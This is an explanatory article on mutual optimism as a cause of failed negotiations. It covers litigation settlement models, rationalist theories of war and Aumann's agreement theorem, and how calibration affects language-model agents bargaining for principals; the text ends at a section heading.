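# Mutual optimism and bargaining failure between negotiating AI agents

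## What is mutual optimism, and why is a failed negotiation a puzzle?

Mutual optimism occurs when the two sides of a negotiation each rate their own chances, if the talks fail, so highly that the two estimates add up to more than is possible. For example, if a plaintiff expects a 70% chance of winning at trial and the defendant expects a 60% chance of winning, the total is 130%, so at least one of them is wrong. Economists who study litigation use the idea to explain why some disputes go to an expensive trial, and political scientists have used it to explain wars. People and firms can now have AI agents built on large language models bargain for them. The idea is also relevant to these agents, because they too need some estimate of what will happen if there is no deal.

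A boundary dispute in Ontario shows how much a failed negotiation can cost. In *Miner-Tremblay et el. v. Rintoul*, two sets of neighbours spent 12 days in court over a small strip of land of nominal value, though the trial judge wrote that an agreement "could have easily rectified the issue" (Johnston, 2025). The plaintiffs' legal bill was $121,610 and the defendants' was $137,000. The plaintiffs won on the boundary and were awarded $2,000 in nominal damages, and the judge ordered the defendants to pay $25,000 plus tax towards the plaintiffs' expenses. Each side paid the rest of its own bill, which left even the winners roughly $95,000 out of pocket.

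Johnston faulted both sides for pressing claims with little chance of success. The plaintiffs sought damages for which they had almost no evidence, and the defendants claimed the strip by adverse possession, or long use. It is harder to tell whether the neighbours believed in those claims. The judge thought the plaintiffs knew how little evidence they had, and the defendants accused them of suing to punish, a motive that can keep a lawsuit going even when neither side is mistaken about the odds. A real disagreement about the odds is easier to see in *Egan v Motor Services (Bath) Ltd* (2007), an English appeal about a new Audi whose buyer said it pulled to the left. The dealer's tests showed no such fault, while the buyer's independent test supported the complaint. So each side went to court with a test in its favour, and together they spent about £100,000 on a claim worth about £6,000.

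Such cases are puzzling because the parties can foresee what they will lose by fighting. Whatever a court will eventually order, the two sides could agree to the same thing beforehand and save their legal fees. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that the same is true of states. As long as both sides lose something by fighting, both would have done better to reach the same final outcome without it. An explanation of a war or a lawsuit therefore has to show what kept the parties from finding a deal that both preferred, as well as why fighting looked attractive. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Sunstein, 2000) calls the cause of such failures a "major unsolved riddle" for the social sciences, especially because negotiations usually last long enough to give the parties ample chance to talk.

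### The vocabulary of bargaining

Suppose a shop wants to sell a used van. A dealer has promised the shop $9,000 for it, and the only interested buyer can get an equally good van elsewhere for $12,000. These are the parties' *outside options*, what each gets if there is no agreement. They determine the *reservation values*, the worst terms each party would accept. The shop will take no less than $9,000, and the buyer will pay no more than $12,000. Any price in between is better for both than no deal, and this set of prices is the *settlement range*. The *surplus*, the total gain from agreeing, is $3,000, and the price only determines how they split it. If they haggle until the buyer leaves, they lose the $3,000. This outcome is an *impasse*, the end of a negotiation without agreement even though some agreement would have left both sides better off.

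A negotiation that ends without a deal is an impasse only if some deal would have benefited both parties. If the other van cost only $8,000, no price would suit both parties, and walking away would be the right decision. The *agreement rate*, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, should therefore count only negotiations in which a mutually beneficial deal exists, because otherwise a negotiator that accepted every deal would get a perfect score even when it should have refused some.

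Costly delay destroys part of the surplus even though the parties eventually agree, as when a strike ends after six weeks in a new contract. In the usual economic account, which Babcock and colleagues summarise, bargainers accept this delay to signal their reservation values. For example, a union holds out to show that it can.

Both outside options in the van sale are fixed sums, but in a lawsuit the outside option is a trial, whose value the parties have to estimate. Fearon gives an example in which two parties divide $100. If they do not agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Now suppose that each is certain of winning. Each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that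 much. The parties see no settlement range, but one still exists because the real odds have not changed. An even split would give each of them $50, while fighting would still give each $30 on average. The breakdown is therefore an impasse, even though each side is right to walk away given its own estimate.

The example assumes that the parties do not like gambling for its own sake and that they can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon considers neither assumption especially strong. When what they are fighting over is hard to divide, the parties can often add a payment or link the dispute to another issue.

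### Why deals fail

Mutual optimism is one of four main explanations of impasse. The parties expect too much from their outside options, so no offer looks good enough to both. A second explanation is *private information*, where one side knows facts relevant to the outcome that the other does not, and may have reason to hide or misstate them. Third, the parties may be unable to commit. Both can see a good deal, but one of them would later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. Fourth, people may refuse terms they consider unfair, even when refusing leaves them worse off. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) documents that people tend to judge fairness in their own favour, which makes this problem worse.

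Concern for fairness can stop a deal even when both sides agree on what each would get without one. Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, gave 190 people either an easy or a hard general knowledge quiz, then had them bargain in pairs over a sum that depended on how well the pair had done. Easy quizzes lead people to overrate themselves compared with others. Everyone knew that a pair that did not agree within ten minutes would get nothing. After the easy quiz, 15% of pairs failed to agree, against 4% after the hard one, and people disagreed more about what share each of them deserved. Given the group sizes, these percentages amount to only about seven failures in 47 pairs and two in 48. All the failures after the easy quiz came from pairs dividing the smaller of two possible sums.

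### Four errors that are easy to confuse

"Optimism" can refer to several mistakes, with different effects on a negotiation. Fearon's figures also apply to a lawsuit in which the plaintiff claims $100, a trial costs each side $20 and the plaintiff's true chance of winning is 50%. The plaintiff will accept any settlement above its expected award minus $20, and the defendant will pay up to $20 more than the award it expects.

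| Error | Plaintiff's estimate that the plaintiff wins | Defendant's estimate of the same chance | Settlements that both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | $30 to $70 |
| Random error | 60% | 45% | $40 to $65 |
| General tilt towards good outcomes (here, towards claims succeeding) | 65% | 65% | $45 to $85 |
| Tilt towards one's own side | 75% | 25% | None |
| Wrong belief about the other party | 50% | 50% | $30 to $70, but the plaintiff holds out for $80 |

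Random error scatters estimates evenly around the truth. It sometimes pushes the two sides' estimates far enough apart to prevent a deal, but it makes both sides too pessimistic just as often, so the *belief gap*, the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins minus the defendant's estimate of that chance, averages zero over many disputes. A well-known model of litigation by George Priest and Benjamin Klein assumes that the two sides are equally good at predicting trials, so mistakes fall evenly on both. Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, found a different pattern in 2,054 California cases that went to trial or arbitration after settlement talks failed. The plaintiff got no more than the offer it had refused in 61.2% of them, while the defendant did no better than the demand it had refused in only 24.3%. This does not prove that plaintiffs are more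 biased, since the defendants' rarer mistakes were far more expensive, averaging $1.14 million against $43,100 for plaintiffs.

With a general tilt towards good outcomes, both parties lean in the same direction. A forecaster with this habit might expect claims to succeed and projects to finish on time, whoever benefits. In the table the tilt moves the settlement range upwards and leaves its width alone, so the plaintiff can hope for more money but a deal is no harder to reach. (A shared belief that trials are cheap is another matter. It makes settling look less worthwhile to both sides and narrows the range from both ends.)

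Of the four errors, bias towards one's own side is the one that regularly makes two parties disagree in a way that blocks a deal, because it pushes their estimates in opposite directions. It is usually called *self-serving bias*, the tendency to judge what is fair or likely in a way that favours oneself. *Role-induced bias* is a more cautious term for a shift in a prediction towards the side one has been assigned, whatever its psychological cause. It suits software better because it does not presuppose that a program has interests of its own.

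A wrong belief about the other party can make talks fail even when a settlement range exists. The plaintiff in the last row of the table judges the odds correctly but thinks the defendant fears a trial enough to pay $80. The talks fail, and a better forecast of the verdict would not have prevented this. Fearon likewise distinguishes misjudging an opponent's willingness to fight from disagreeing about who would win.

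### When the negotiator is a language model

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage, and then trained further to follow instructions. It becomes a *language-model agent* when it is set up to pursue a goal over several steps. In a negotiation, the agent reads its instructions and the messages so far, writes the next message or offer, and repeats this after each reply until the two sides reach a deal or one of them leaves. The person or organisation it negotiates for is its *principal*. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) explains the classic worry about acting through agents, which is that the agent's interests may not match the principal's. Mutual optimism does not require this mismatch, because an agent that serves its principal faithfully can still turn down a good offer if it has overrated its principal's case.

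How far to trust an agent's estimates depends partly on their *calibration*, or how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, measured calibration for ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions chosen to be very hard. The average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual share of right answers ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points. These figures do not carry over to forecasts of a trial, because the models were rating their own answers to unusually hard questions. Even two well-calibrated forecasters can give different odds for the same case if they have seen different documents.

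An agent states a probability when asked, but the offers it makes and refuses also imply one. Suppose the plaintiff's agent in the $100 lawsuit puts the chance of winning at 60%. A trial is then worth $40 to its principal, yet the agent rejects a final offer of $55. Financially, that refusal makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 75%. The agent might be bluffing or following an instruction to be tough. The stated 60% may also have played no part in the decision. Stating a probability and choosing an action are separate tasks for a language model, and its answers to the two may be inconsistent.

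Experiments disagree about how often models' choices fit their stated confidence. Wang and colleagues told models that they would gain one point for a right answer, lose points for a wrong one, and neither gain nor lose points for declining to answer. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least about 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, about 99%. The models still answered almost everything. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made hardly any difference. But when Wang and colleagues applied the rule for them, using the models' stated confidence, all ten lost fewer points on the hardest questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports a more favourable result for models that had to accept or decline contracts, whose choices were approximately rational given their stated chances of success.

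Part of the difference may come from how capable the models are. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each of nine models 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases. The cases were patients who might have kidney disease, games in which players hunt for a hidden enemy, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. Some questions asked for a probability and most asked for a decision. For the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power available from all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher probability to act when a choice was framed as a bet than when an equivalent choice was worded differently. The study did not test bargaining, where an agent also has reasons to conceal its estimate.

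Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning the model had produced. Two copies of one model can therefore form different estimates from the same file before either has a side to favour, and bring those estimates into a negotiation.

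## When does optimism on both sides rule out a settlement?

Two sides can both overrate their chances and still settle, because settling saves them the cost of a trial. Optimism rules out a settlement only when the gap between the judgments they expect is larger than their combined saving. William Landes, John Gould and Richard Posner derived this condition in the early 1970s, and Steven Shavell later extended their model to different rules about who pays the legal bills.

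### The settlement condition

Suppose a plaintiff sues for a sum J, and both sides expect the court to award all of it if the plaintiff wins. The plaintiff estimates its chance of winning at pP, and the defendant estimates the plaintiff's chance at pD. Each side pays its own trial costs, cP for the plaintiff and cD for the defendant, and settling is free. Both sides are *risk neutral*, meaning that they care only about how much money they can expect on average.

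The plaintiff expects a trial to bring in pP·J and to cost cP, so it will accept nothing below pP·J − cP. The defendant expects to lose pD·J and to spend cD, so it will pay nothing above pD·J + cD. These are the two reservation values. The settlement range is empty when the plaintiff's minimum is higher than the defendant's maximum:

pP·J − cP > pD·J + cD

Collecting the costs on one side gives the condition in its usual form:

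(pP − pD)·J > cP + cD

The left-hand side is the belief gap multiplied by the amount at stake, and the right-hand side is what the two parties would together save by avoiding a trial. Dividing both sides by J shows that no settlement is possible when the belief gap is larger than the total cost of a trial as a share of the stake. Since the defendant rates its own chance of success at 1 − pD, the belief gap is also the amount by which the sum of the two parties' estimates of their own success exceeds 100%.

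Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while the defendant thinks the plaintiff's chance is 40%. The plaintiff expects an award of $70,000 and the defendant expects to pay $40,000, a difference of $30,000. If a trial costs each side $10,000, the plaintiff wants at least $60,000 and the defendant will pay at most $50,000, so no settlement is acceptable to both. If it costs each side $20,000, both would accept any settlement between $50,000 and $60,000. The beliefs are the same in both cases, so cheaper trials make it harder to settle when the parties disagree about the odds.

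A plaintiff who is confident of winning can still settle if the defendant agrees about the odds. Shavell (2003) points out in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* that trials result when the plaintiff is more confident than the defendant thinks is justified. The size of the claim matters too. If the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by 10 percentage points, the gap is worth $1,000 in a $10,000 case and $100,000 in a $1 million case. But legal bills also tend to grow with the stake, so it is unclear whether larger claims should go to trial more often.

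The condition includes only the costs that a settlement would avoid. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee subtract the costs of settling from the costs of a trial. Fees already paid are also excluded, because a settlement can't recover them. As a trial approaches and the parties spend more, settling saves them less, so a given gap between their beliefs is more likely to prevent a settlement.

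Even when a settlement range exists, the parties may fail to settle, for example because one of them has private information. Optimism also affects the price. *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (Gans, 2024) assumes that the parties split their perceived surplus equally, which puts the settlement in the middle of the range. In the $20,000 version of the example, they would settle at $55,000. Had the plaintiff put its chance at 50% instead of 70%, they would have settled at $45,000, so the plaintiff gains $10,000 from the extra optimism if the parties still settle.

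Bar-Gill (2006) models litigants under two pressures, competition in the market for legal services and imitation of those who do well, and finds that both favour cautiously optimistic litigants. This may be one reason why optimism persists.

### Disagreement without bias

Random error alone, without any psychological bias, can make the two sides' beliefs differ enough to rule out a settlement. A simple calculation shows how often this happens.

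Suppose the total cost of a trial is 30% of the stake, so a belief gap above 30 points leaves no settlement range. Each side's estimate is the true chance plus an independent, normally distributed error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 15 points, so about two thirds of estimates land within 15 points of the truth. The belief gap is the difference between the two estimates, and because the variances of independent errors add up, its standard deviation is the square root of 15² + 15², or about 21 points. A gap of 30 points is then 1.41 standard deviations above the average of zero. The gap exceeds that in about 8% of disputes, which have no settlement range even though neither side is biased in its own favor on average.

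Now let each side also lean 10 points towards itself. The average belief gap rises from zero to 20 points, and an unlucky error of only 10 more is enough to close the range. That happens in about 32% of disputes. The same calculation gives the share of disputes without a range for other leans, and for forecasters who are twice as accurate:

| Lean of each side towards itself | Standard deviation of errors: 15 points | Standard deviation of errors: 7.5 points |
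|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0.2% |
| 5 points | 17% | 3% |
| 10 points | 32% | 17% |
| 15 points | 50% | 50% |
| 20 points | 68% | 83% |

Better forecasting almost removes the problem when both parties are unbiased, but it helps much less when each is biased in its own favor. If their combined bias exceeds the threshold, reducing random error makes a settlement less likely, because large errors sometimes bring the two estimates close enough by chance.

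Assuming independent errors probably overstates how often a settlement is ruled out. Lawyers on both sides read many of the same documents and precedents, so they can make the same mistakes. A shared mistake moves both estimates in the same direction and leaves the gap between them unchanged. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the 8% in the example falls to about 2%. The 32% falls only to 25%, because the two sides are biased in opposite directions and those biases do not cancel.

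It is also hard to infer from the failure rate of disputes whether the parties were biased. Errors with a standard deviation of 10 points and a bias of 5 points on each side produce the same 8% failure rate as errors with a standard deviation of 15 points and no bias.

### Which disputes reach trial

The calculation works for disputes with middling odds but fails near the extremes, where an error of 15 points can push an estimate above 100%. Klerman and Lee suggest that this may be why George Priest and Benjamin Klein, in their 1984 article *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, modelled errors about the facts of a case and derived the probabilities from them.

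In Priest and Klein's model, each dispute is a point on a line, and the legal standard is a fixed point on the same line. In a negligence case, the line might measure how careless the defendant was. The plaintiff is certain to win if the defendant's carelessness was beyond the standard, and certain to lose otherwise. Both sides know where the standard is, but each observes the position of their dispute with an independent, normally distributed error. Allowing for that error, each side calculates the probability that the true position is beyond the standard. A trial follows if, under the settlement condition, the two probabilities are too far apart for a settlement.

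The same disagreement about the facts can produce a large or a small belief gap. Klerman and Lee give an example in which the plaintiff's reading of the facts falls exactly on the legal standard, so the plaintiff expects a 50% chance of winning. The defendant's reading is one standard deviation more favourable to the defendant, which puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%, a gap of 34 points. If both readings shift two standard deviations in the defendant's favour, the estimates become 2.2% and 0.1%, and the gap shrinks to about 2 points. Close cases are therefore much more likely to reach trial than clear ones.

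Priest and Klein's best-known prediction, that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials, follows from this. As both sides judge the facts more accurately, only disputes very near the standard can still produce a large enough gap, and about as many of those fall on one side of the standard as on the other. The prediction holds wherever the law sets the standard and whatever the mix of disputes, provided both sides have the same amount at stake.

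Priest and Klein supported the prediction with simulations and a graphical argument. More than thirty years later, Lee and Klerman (2016) proved in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* that the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50% as the parties' errors shrink towards zero. A more practical version of the claim is that the win rate at trial will be closer to 50% than if every dispute were tried. Lee and Klerman found that when the parties' estimates are less accurate, this is only sometimes true. Gelbach (2016) shows that under the Landes–Posner–Gould rule any win rate is possible, depending on what the parties believe.

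Most studies of real trials do not find a win rate of 50%, but Klerman and Lee explain why this is a weak test. The prediction applies in the limit as the share of cases tried falls to zero, and it assumes equal stakes, which the parties often don't have. A better test is whether win rates approach 50% as trials become rarer. Joel Waldfogel found this pattern in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (1995). Plaintiffs won close to half of trials where only about a tenth of cases were tried, and win rates varied widely where trials were more common. In *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* (1999), Peter Siegelman and Waldfogel fitted the full model to trial rates and win rates together, and it matched the data for four of six types of case.

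Only about 1% of American cases went to trial, so Priest and Klein inferred that the rest settled and that real litigation was close to the limit. But judges end many cases without a trial by ruling on motions. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two thirds, and say that in other countries it is often 20% or lower. Priest and Klein also set the cost threshold at one third of the stake, because American plaintiffs' lawyers usually work for a third of what their client receives. Klerman and Lee object that the client pays this share of a settlement too, so the fee gives the client no reason to settle. They also object that the figure leaves out the defendant's costs.

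Their more general claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has fared much better. In one study that Klerman and Lee describe, David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review medical malpractice files, including those for settled claims. Of the claims that involved a real medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. One exception is a study of closing statements from New York City cases, which found that trial awards, adjusted for the chance of losing, were almost identical to settlements. The idea that close cases are the most likely to be tried also remains largely valid when the theory is changed so that each side has only part of the relevant information, according to Klerman, Lee and Liu's *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*.

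Selection of this kind can make litigants look more biased than they are. In the earlier calculation with unbiased errors, the belief gap averages zero across all disputes. Among the 8% that cannot settle, it averages about 40 points, and each side appears to have overrated its chances by about 20 points. Anyone who studied only the trials would see strong optimism on both sides, even though no one was prone to it. Every case in the California sample had also failed to settle, so the same caution applies to Kiser and colleagues' finding that many plaintiffs did no better at trial than an offer they had refused.

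### Risk, damages and unequal stakes

The basic condition assumes that both sides are indifferent to risk, agree about the size of the award and have the same sum at stake. Relaxing any of these assumptions changes the threshold.

Most people would rather have a certain sum than a gamble with the same average value, and this *risk aversion* makes settlement easier. *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (Shavell, 1981) gives the example of a $10,000 claim in which a trial would cost the plaintiff $1,000 and the defendant $1,500. The defendant thinks the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning and will pay up to $6,500 to settle. The plaintiff puts the chance at 76%, which makes a trial worth $6,600 on average, so a risk-neutral plaintiff would refuse $6,500. But if the plaintiff has only $5,000 and values money according to its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last, any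 settlement between about $6,050 and $6,500 would be acceptable to both sides. Risk aversion helps less when a party is a large company or an insurer, which has less reason to pay for certainty.

Prospect theory, a psychological account of choices under risk, predicts that people avoid risk when they might gain a lot and seek it when they might lose a lot. Research Features explains that this makes defendants more likely than plaintiffs to gamble. Suppose both sides of the $100,000 lawsuit agree that the chances are even and that a trial would cost each of them $10,000. A risk-neutral defendant would pay up to $60,000 to settle. But if the defendant would rather go to trial than pay more than $35,000, no settlement is possible, because the plaintiff wants at least $40,000. An outsider who assumed the defendant was risk-neutral would infer that it put the plaintiff's chance of winning at only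 25%. Hylton (2023) builds a model of litigation on such attitudes to risk and suggests that prospect theory can provide a foundation for the mutual optimism model.

The parties may also disagree about how much a court would award. Settlement is then impossible if the difference between their expected judgments, pP·JP − pD·JD, exceeds the combined costs of a trial. In an example from Shavell's 2003 work, both sides give the plaintiff a 60% chance of winning, but the plaintiff expects an award of $200,000 and the defendant expects $100,000. A trial would cost the plaintiff $30,000 and the defendant $20,000, so the plaintiff will accept no less than $90,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $80,000. They cannot settle even though the belief gap, which concerns only the chance of winning, is zero.

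Payments for pain and suffering are a likely source of such disagreement because they are hard to predict. Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov (2012), in *Playing against an Apparent Opponent*, model parties who each expect an award that favors them and assume the other side expects the same amount. Bias on either side makes a dispute more likely to go to trial. A legal cap on these awards can increase the number of trials if it is low compared with what the defendant expects and high compared with what the plaintiff expects.

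A verdict can also matter more to one side than to the other. In the original $100,000 example, the defendant might fear that a defeat would bring further lawsuits, so that losing would cost it $150,000. If it still puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 40%, and each side's costs are still $10,000, the most it will pay rises from $50,000 to $70,000. The plaintiff's minimum is still $60,000, so the two sides can now settle for any amount between $60,000 and $70,000, whereas before they could not settle at all. Settlement becomes harder if the plaintiff wants to expose the defendant in public, or to punish it as the Ontario neighbours were accused of doing. A trial is then worth more to the plaintiff than its expected award, so the plaintiff's minimum rises.

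Unequal stakes also change who wins at trial. A defendant with more to lose pays to settle most of the cases it might well lose, so the cases that go to trial tend to favour it. Lee and Klerman proved that, as the parties' predictions become more accurate, the side with more at stake wins more than half the trials.

Finally, the threshold depends on who makes the decision. In another of Shavell's examples, a plaintiff lost $100,000 and received $60,000 from an insurer, which is entitled to the first $60,000 of any recovery. The insurer also pays the $15,000 cost of a trial. If both put the chance of winning at 50%, the insurer would accept any settlement above $15,000, while the plaintiff, who pays none of the costs, would hold out for $80,000. A single uninsured plaintiff with the same estimate would accept $35,000.

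### When the loser pays both sides' costs

In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Under the *English rule*, the loser pays both sides' lawyers. The English rule makes a settlement harder to reach when both sides are optimistic, because each expects the other to pay.

The plaintiff now pays legal costs only if it loses, but then it pays all of them. Its minimum becomes pP·J − (1 − pP)(cP + cD). The defendant's maximum becomes pD·J + pD(cP + cD). Writing C for the total cost, the range is empty when

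pP − pD > C / (J + C)

The threshold when each side pays its own costs is C/J, which is always higher than the threshold when the loser pays both sides' costs. In the $100,000 example where a trial costs each side $20,000, switching to loser-pays lowers the threshold from 40 points to about 29, which is less than the parties' gap of 30. The plaintiff's minimum rises to $58,000 and the defendant's maximum falls to $56,000, so the settlement range disappears.

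Money already spent doesn't affect the decision to settle when each side pays its own costs, but it adds to the amount at stake when the loser pays. If the parties have already spent S and a trial would cost a further C, the threshold under the loser-pays rule is C/(J + S + C). The English dispute over the Audi involved a claim of about £6,000 and total costs of about £100,000. If the parties had foreseen the whole bill at the start, only a belief gap above 94 points would have prevented a deal. If they had already spent £80,000 and had £20,000 to go, a gap of 19 points would have been enough, assuming the loser had to refund everything.

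A loser-pays rule does not necessarily increase the total number of trials. It makes the outcome riskier, which encourages risk-averse parties to settle. It also affects who sues. Shavell's 1981 analysis finds that, if both sides face equal costs, the rule encourages plaintiffs who rate their chances above 50% and discourages those who rate them lower. Where most claims are weak, the drop in lawsuits could outweigh the lower settlement rate. The rule can also make settlement more likely when the parties disagree about damages. A plaintiff who puts the chance of a plaintiff win lower than the defendant does, but expects a much larger award, has more reason to settle if the loser pays.

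### Optimism that raises spending

All these versions of the condition treat the cost of a trial as fixed, but in practice the parties decide how much to spend. *Estimating the Costs and Benefits of the Judiciary* (De Mot, Fabbri and Rickman, 2018) reports that litigants spend more when the stakes are higher, and lists more frequent settlement among the benefits of higher costs.

Depoorter and De Mot (2022), in *Optimism & Expenditures*, challenge the usual view that optimism makes trials more likely. A plaintiff who overrates the award has a reason to spend more on winning it, and the defendant adjusts its own spending in response. Settling then saves the parties more. If the extra trial costs exceed the extra disagreement about the award, optimism widens the settlement range.

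In their model, the plaintiff's chance of winning depends on the merits of the case and on how much each side spends. Suppose the claim is for $100,000 and the plaintiff would have a 20% chance of winning if both sides spent the same. In the simplest version of the model, realistic parties would each spend $16,000, and the settlement range would run from the plaintiff's minimum of $4,000 to the defendant's maximum of $36,000. If the plaintiff instead expects an award of $150,000, it plans to spend about $29,800 and the defendant about $19,800. The plaintiff's minimum rises to about $11,200, but the defendant's maximum rises more, to about $47,100, so the range widens from $32,000 to about $36,000.

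The result depends on the strength of the case. If the plaintiff would have an even chance with equal spending, the same optimism shrinks the settlement range from $50,000 to $30,000. Total spending rises by $10,000 to $60,000, but the two sides' expected judgments move $30,000 apart.

The argument also needs both sides to foresee the higher legal bills while they can still avoid them. If a plaintiff negotiates with a modest legal budget in mind and raises it only after talks have failed, the extra spending does nothing to help the parties settle. Where optimism does widen the settlement range, it does so by making trial more expensive. If the parties to the weaker claim still fail to settle, their trial costs almost $50,000 instead of $32,000.

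## Can two rational parties stay optimistic after they have talked?

The settlement condition takes the two sides' estimates as fixed, but negotiators also learn from each other. A plaintiff who expects to win and sees a well-advised defendant turn down a reasonable offer has some reason to wonder what the defendant knows. If both sides learn in this way, a large gap between their beliefs may not last until the trial. That depends mostly on whether they started from the same beliefs and whether each can trust what the other says.

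### Why an honest difference of opinion should disappear

A *prior* is the probability someone gives an event before seeing their own evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior cannot have different posteriors if those posteriors are *common knowledge*, which means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have seen different evidence and have not shown it to each other.

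Aumann illustrates this with a coin. Two people start out believing that every weighting of the coin is equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, the exchange takes longer, because an estimate of 2/3 could come from one toss or from three heads in four. But each learns a little more from the other's revised estimates, and the theorem implies that they will keep revising until they agree.

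The proof starts with all the situations consistent with what is common knowledge between a plaintiff and a defendant. If the plaintiff estimates its chance of winning at 70% in every one of these situations, then it must win in 70% of them, weighted by the shared prior. If the defendant puts the same chance at 40% in every one, then the plaintiff must win in 40% of them under the same weighting, which contradicts the first result.

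Two rational parties can still disagree when each knows the other's estimate. In an example from Aumann, one person's estimate is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3. Both know this, but they still differ because the second is unsure whether the first knows the second's figure. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out that the proof of Aumann's theorem also relies on assumptions that the theorem leaves unstated. For example, it must be common knowledge that the two people share a prior and that both revise it in the standard way when they learn something.

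The assumption of a shared prior comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias. A simpler obstacle in a lawsuit is that exchanging estimates works only if each side believes the other's figure, and a lawyer who announces a 70% chance of winning may just be bargaining.

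### The argument over war

Political scientists have studied this problem most thoroughly. In *The Causes of War*, the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. Fearon objected that Blainey had attributed the disagreement to irrational moods, which doesn't explain how rational leaders could disagree. By Harsanyi's standard, they could disagree only if they had different information. But leaders who know that the other side has secrets should distrust their own estimates, and both countries could avoid a destructive war by sharing what they know.

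Fearon argues that the parties don't simply share what they know because each wants good terms as well as an agreement, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength or conceal its plans. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to bluff. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

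Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, went further and argued that mutual optimism cannot make rational states fight. They begin with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own number, and decide whether to bet that it is higher. The bet happens only if both agree, and it costs each a small fee. With a 4, Alice is more likely to win than to lose against a random roll. But Bob would not bet on a 3 or lower, so if he is willing to bet, her 4 can at best tie. Bob reasons the same way, so neither will bet on a 4. That makes 5 the lowest number anyone would bet on, so a 5 can at best tie too. Only 6 remains, but two sixes would tie and waste the fee, so nobody bets on any roll.

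Their theorem extends this reasoning to war. If both sides choose to fight, each must expect to do better than by settling, even after accounting for the losses of war. But averaged over all the situations in which war breaks out, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100%, and so do their shares of a settlement. They therefore cannot both gain from fighting, particularly when war causes heavy losses. In this model, even leaders who irrationally ignore unwelcome news cannot go to war through mutual optimism, as long as they never rule out the truth and the way they ignore news meets a further technical condition.

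Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, accept the mathematics of Fey and Ramsay's model but reject its assumption that war requires both sides to choose it, and that either side can instead bring about a settlement whose terms do not depend on who asked for it. They give an example in which a war is worth a quarter of the prize to each side, while the settlement would give four fifths to one side and one fifth to the other. The second side would rather fight, but the first can impose the settlement, so peace does not depend on what either side believes.

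In their own model, one state makes a final offer without knowing how strong its opponent is. If it thinks the opponent is probably weak, it makes a low offer, which a strong opponent rejects. War breaks out only when the first state is optimistic and the second is strong. Fey and Ramsay had already objected that in models like this, the first state learns from the rejection that its opponent is strong. Only one side is then still optimistic on the eve of war, and the two would settle if they had a "hotline" for one more offer.

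Slantchev and Tarar first reply that optimism can survive a rejection when the opponent has more than two possible levels of strength. Suppose the opponent's chance of winning is 25%, 50% or 75%, all equally likely, and a war would cost each side a tenth of the prize. The best first offer is 15% of the prize, which only the weakest opponent accepts. After a rejection, the best second offer is 40%, although only 65% would guarantee peace. Their second reply is that a hotline that is always open removes the threat of war. The state that is content with the status quo can keep talking forever without conceding anything.

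Both sides of this debate assume a common prior. They disagree about whether one party can start a fight alone, and whether optimism that ends before the fighting starts can still count as its cause. On the first point, a lawsuit is closer to Slantchev and Tarar's model, because a plaintiff can go to court without the defendant's consent. A defendant who could block a trial by offering more talks would never have to pay. Fey and Ramsay later considered models in which either side can choose to fight (*Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, 2011). They found that war can occur without mutual optimism, and that mutual optimism does not always lead to war.

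An opponent's willingness to go to trial is evidence about the case, just as a player's willingness to bet is evidence about the roll in the dice game. It is weaker evidence, because a plaintiff with a poor case may threaten a trial in the hope of a better offer, whereas Alice and Bob have no reason to bet on a bad number. Slantchev and Tarar make the same point about states, which cannot easily prove their strength because weak states would make the same claims.

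### When the parties start from different beliefs

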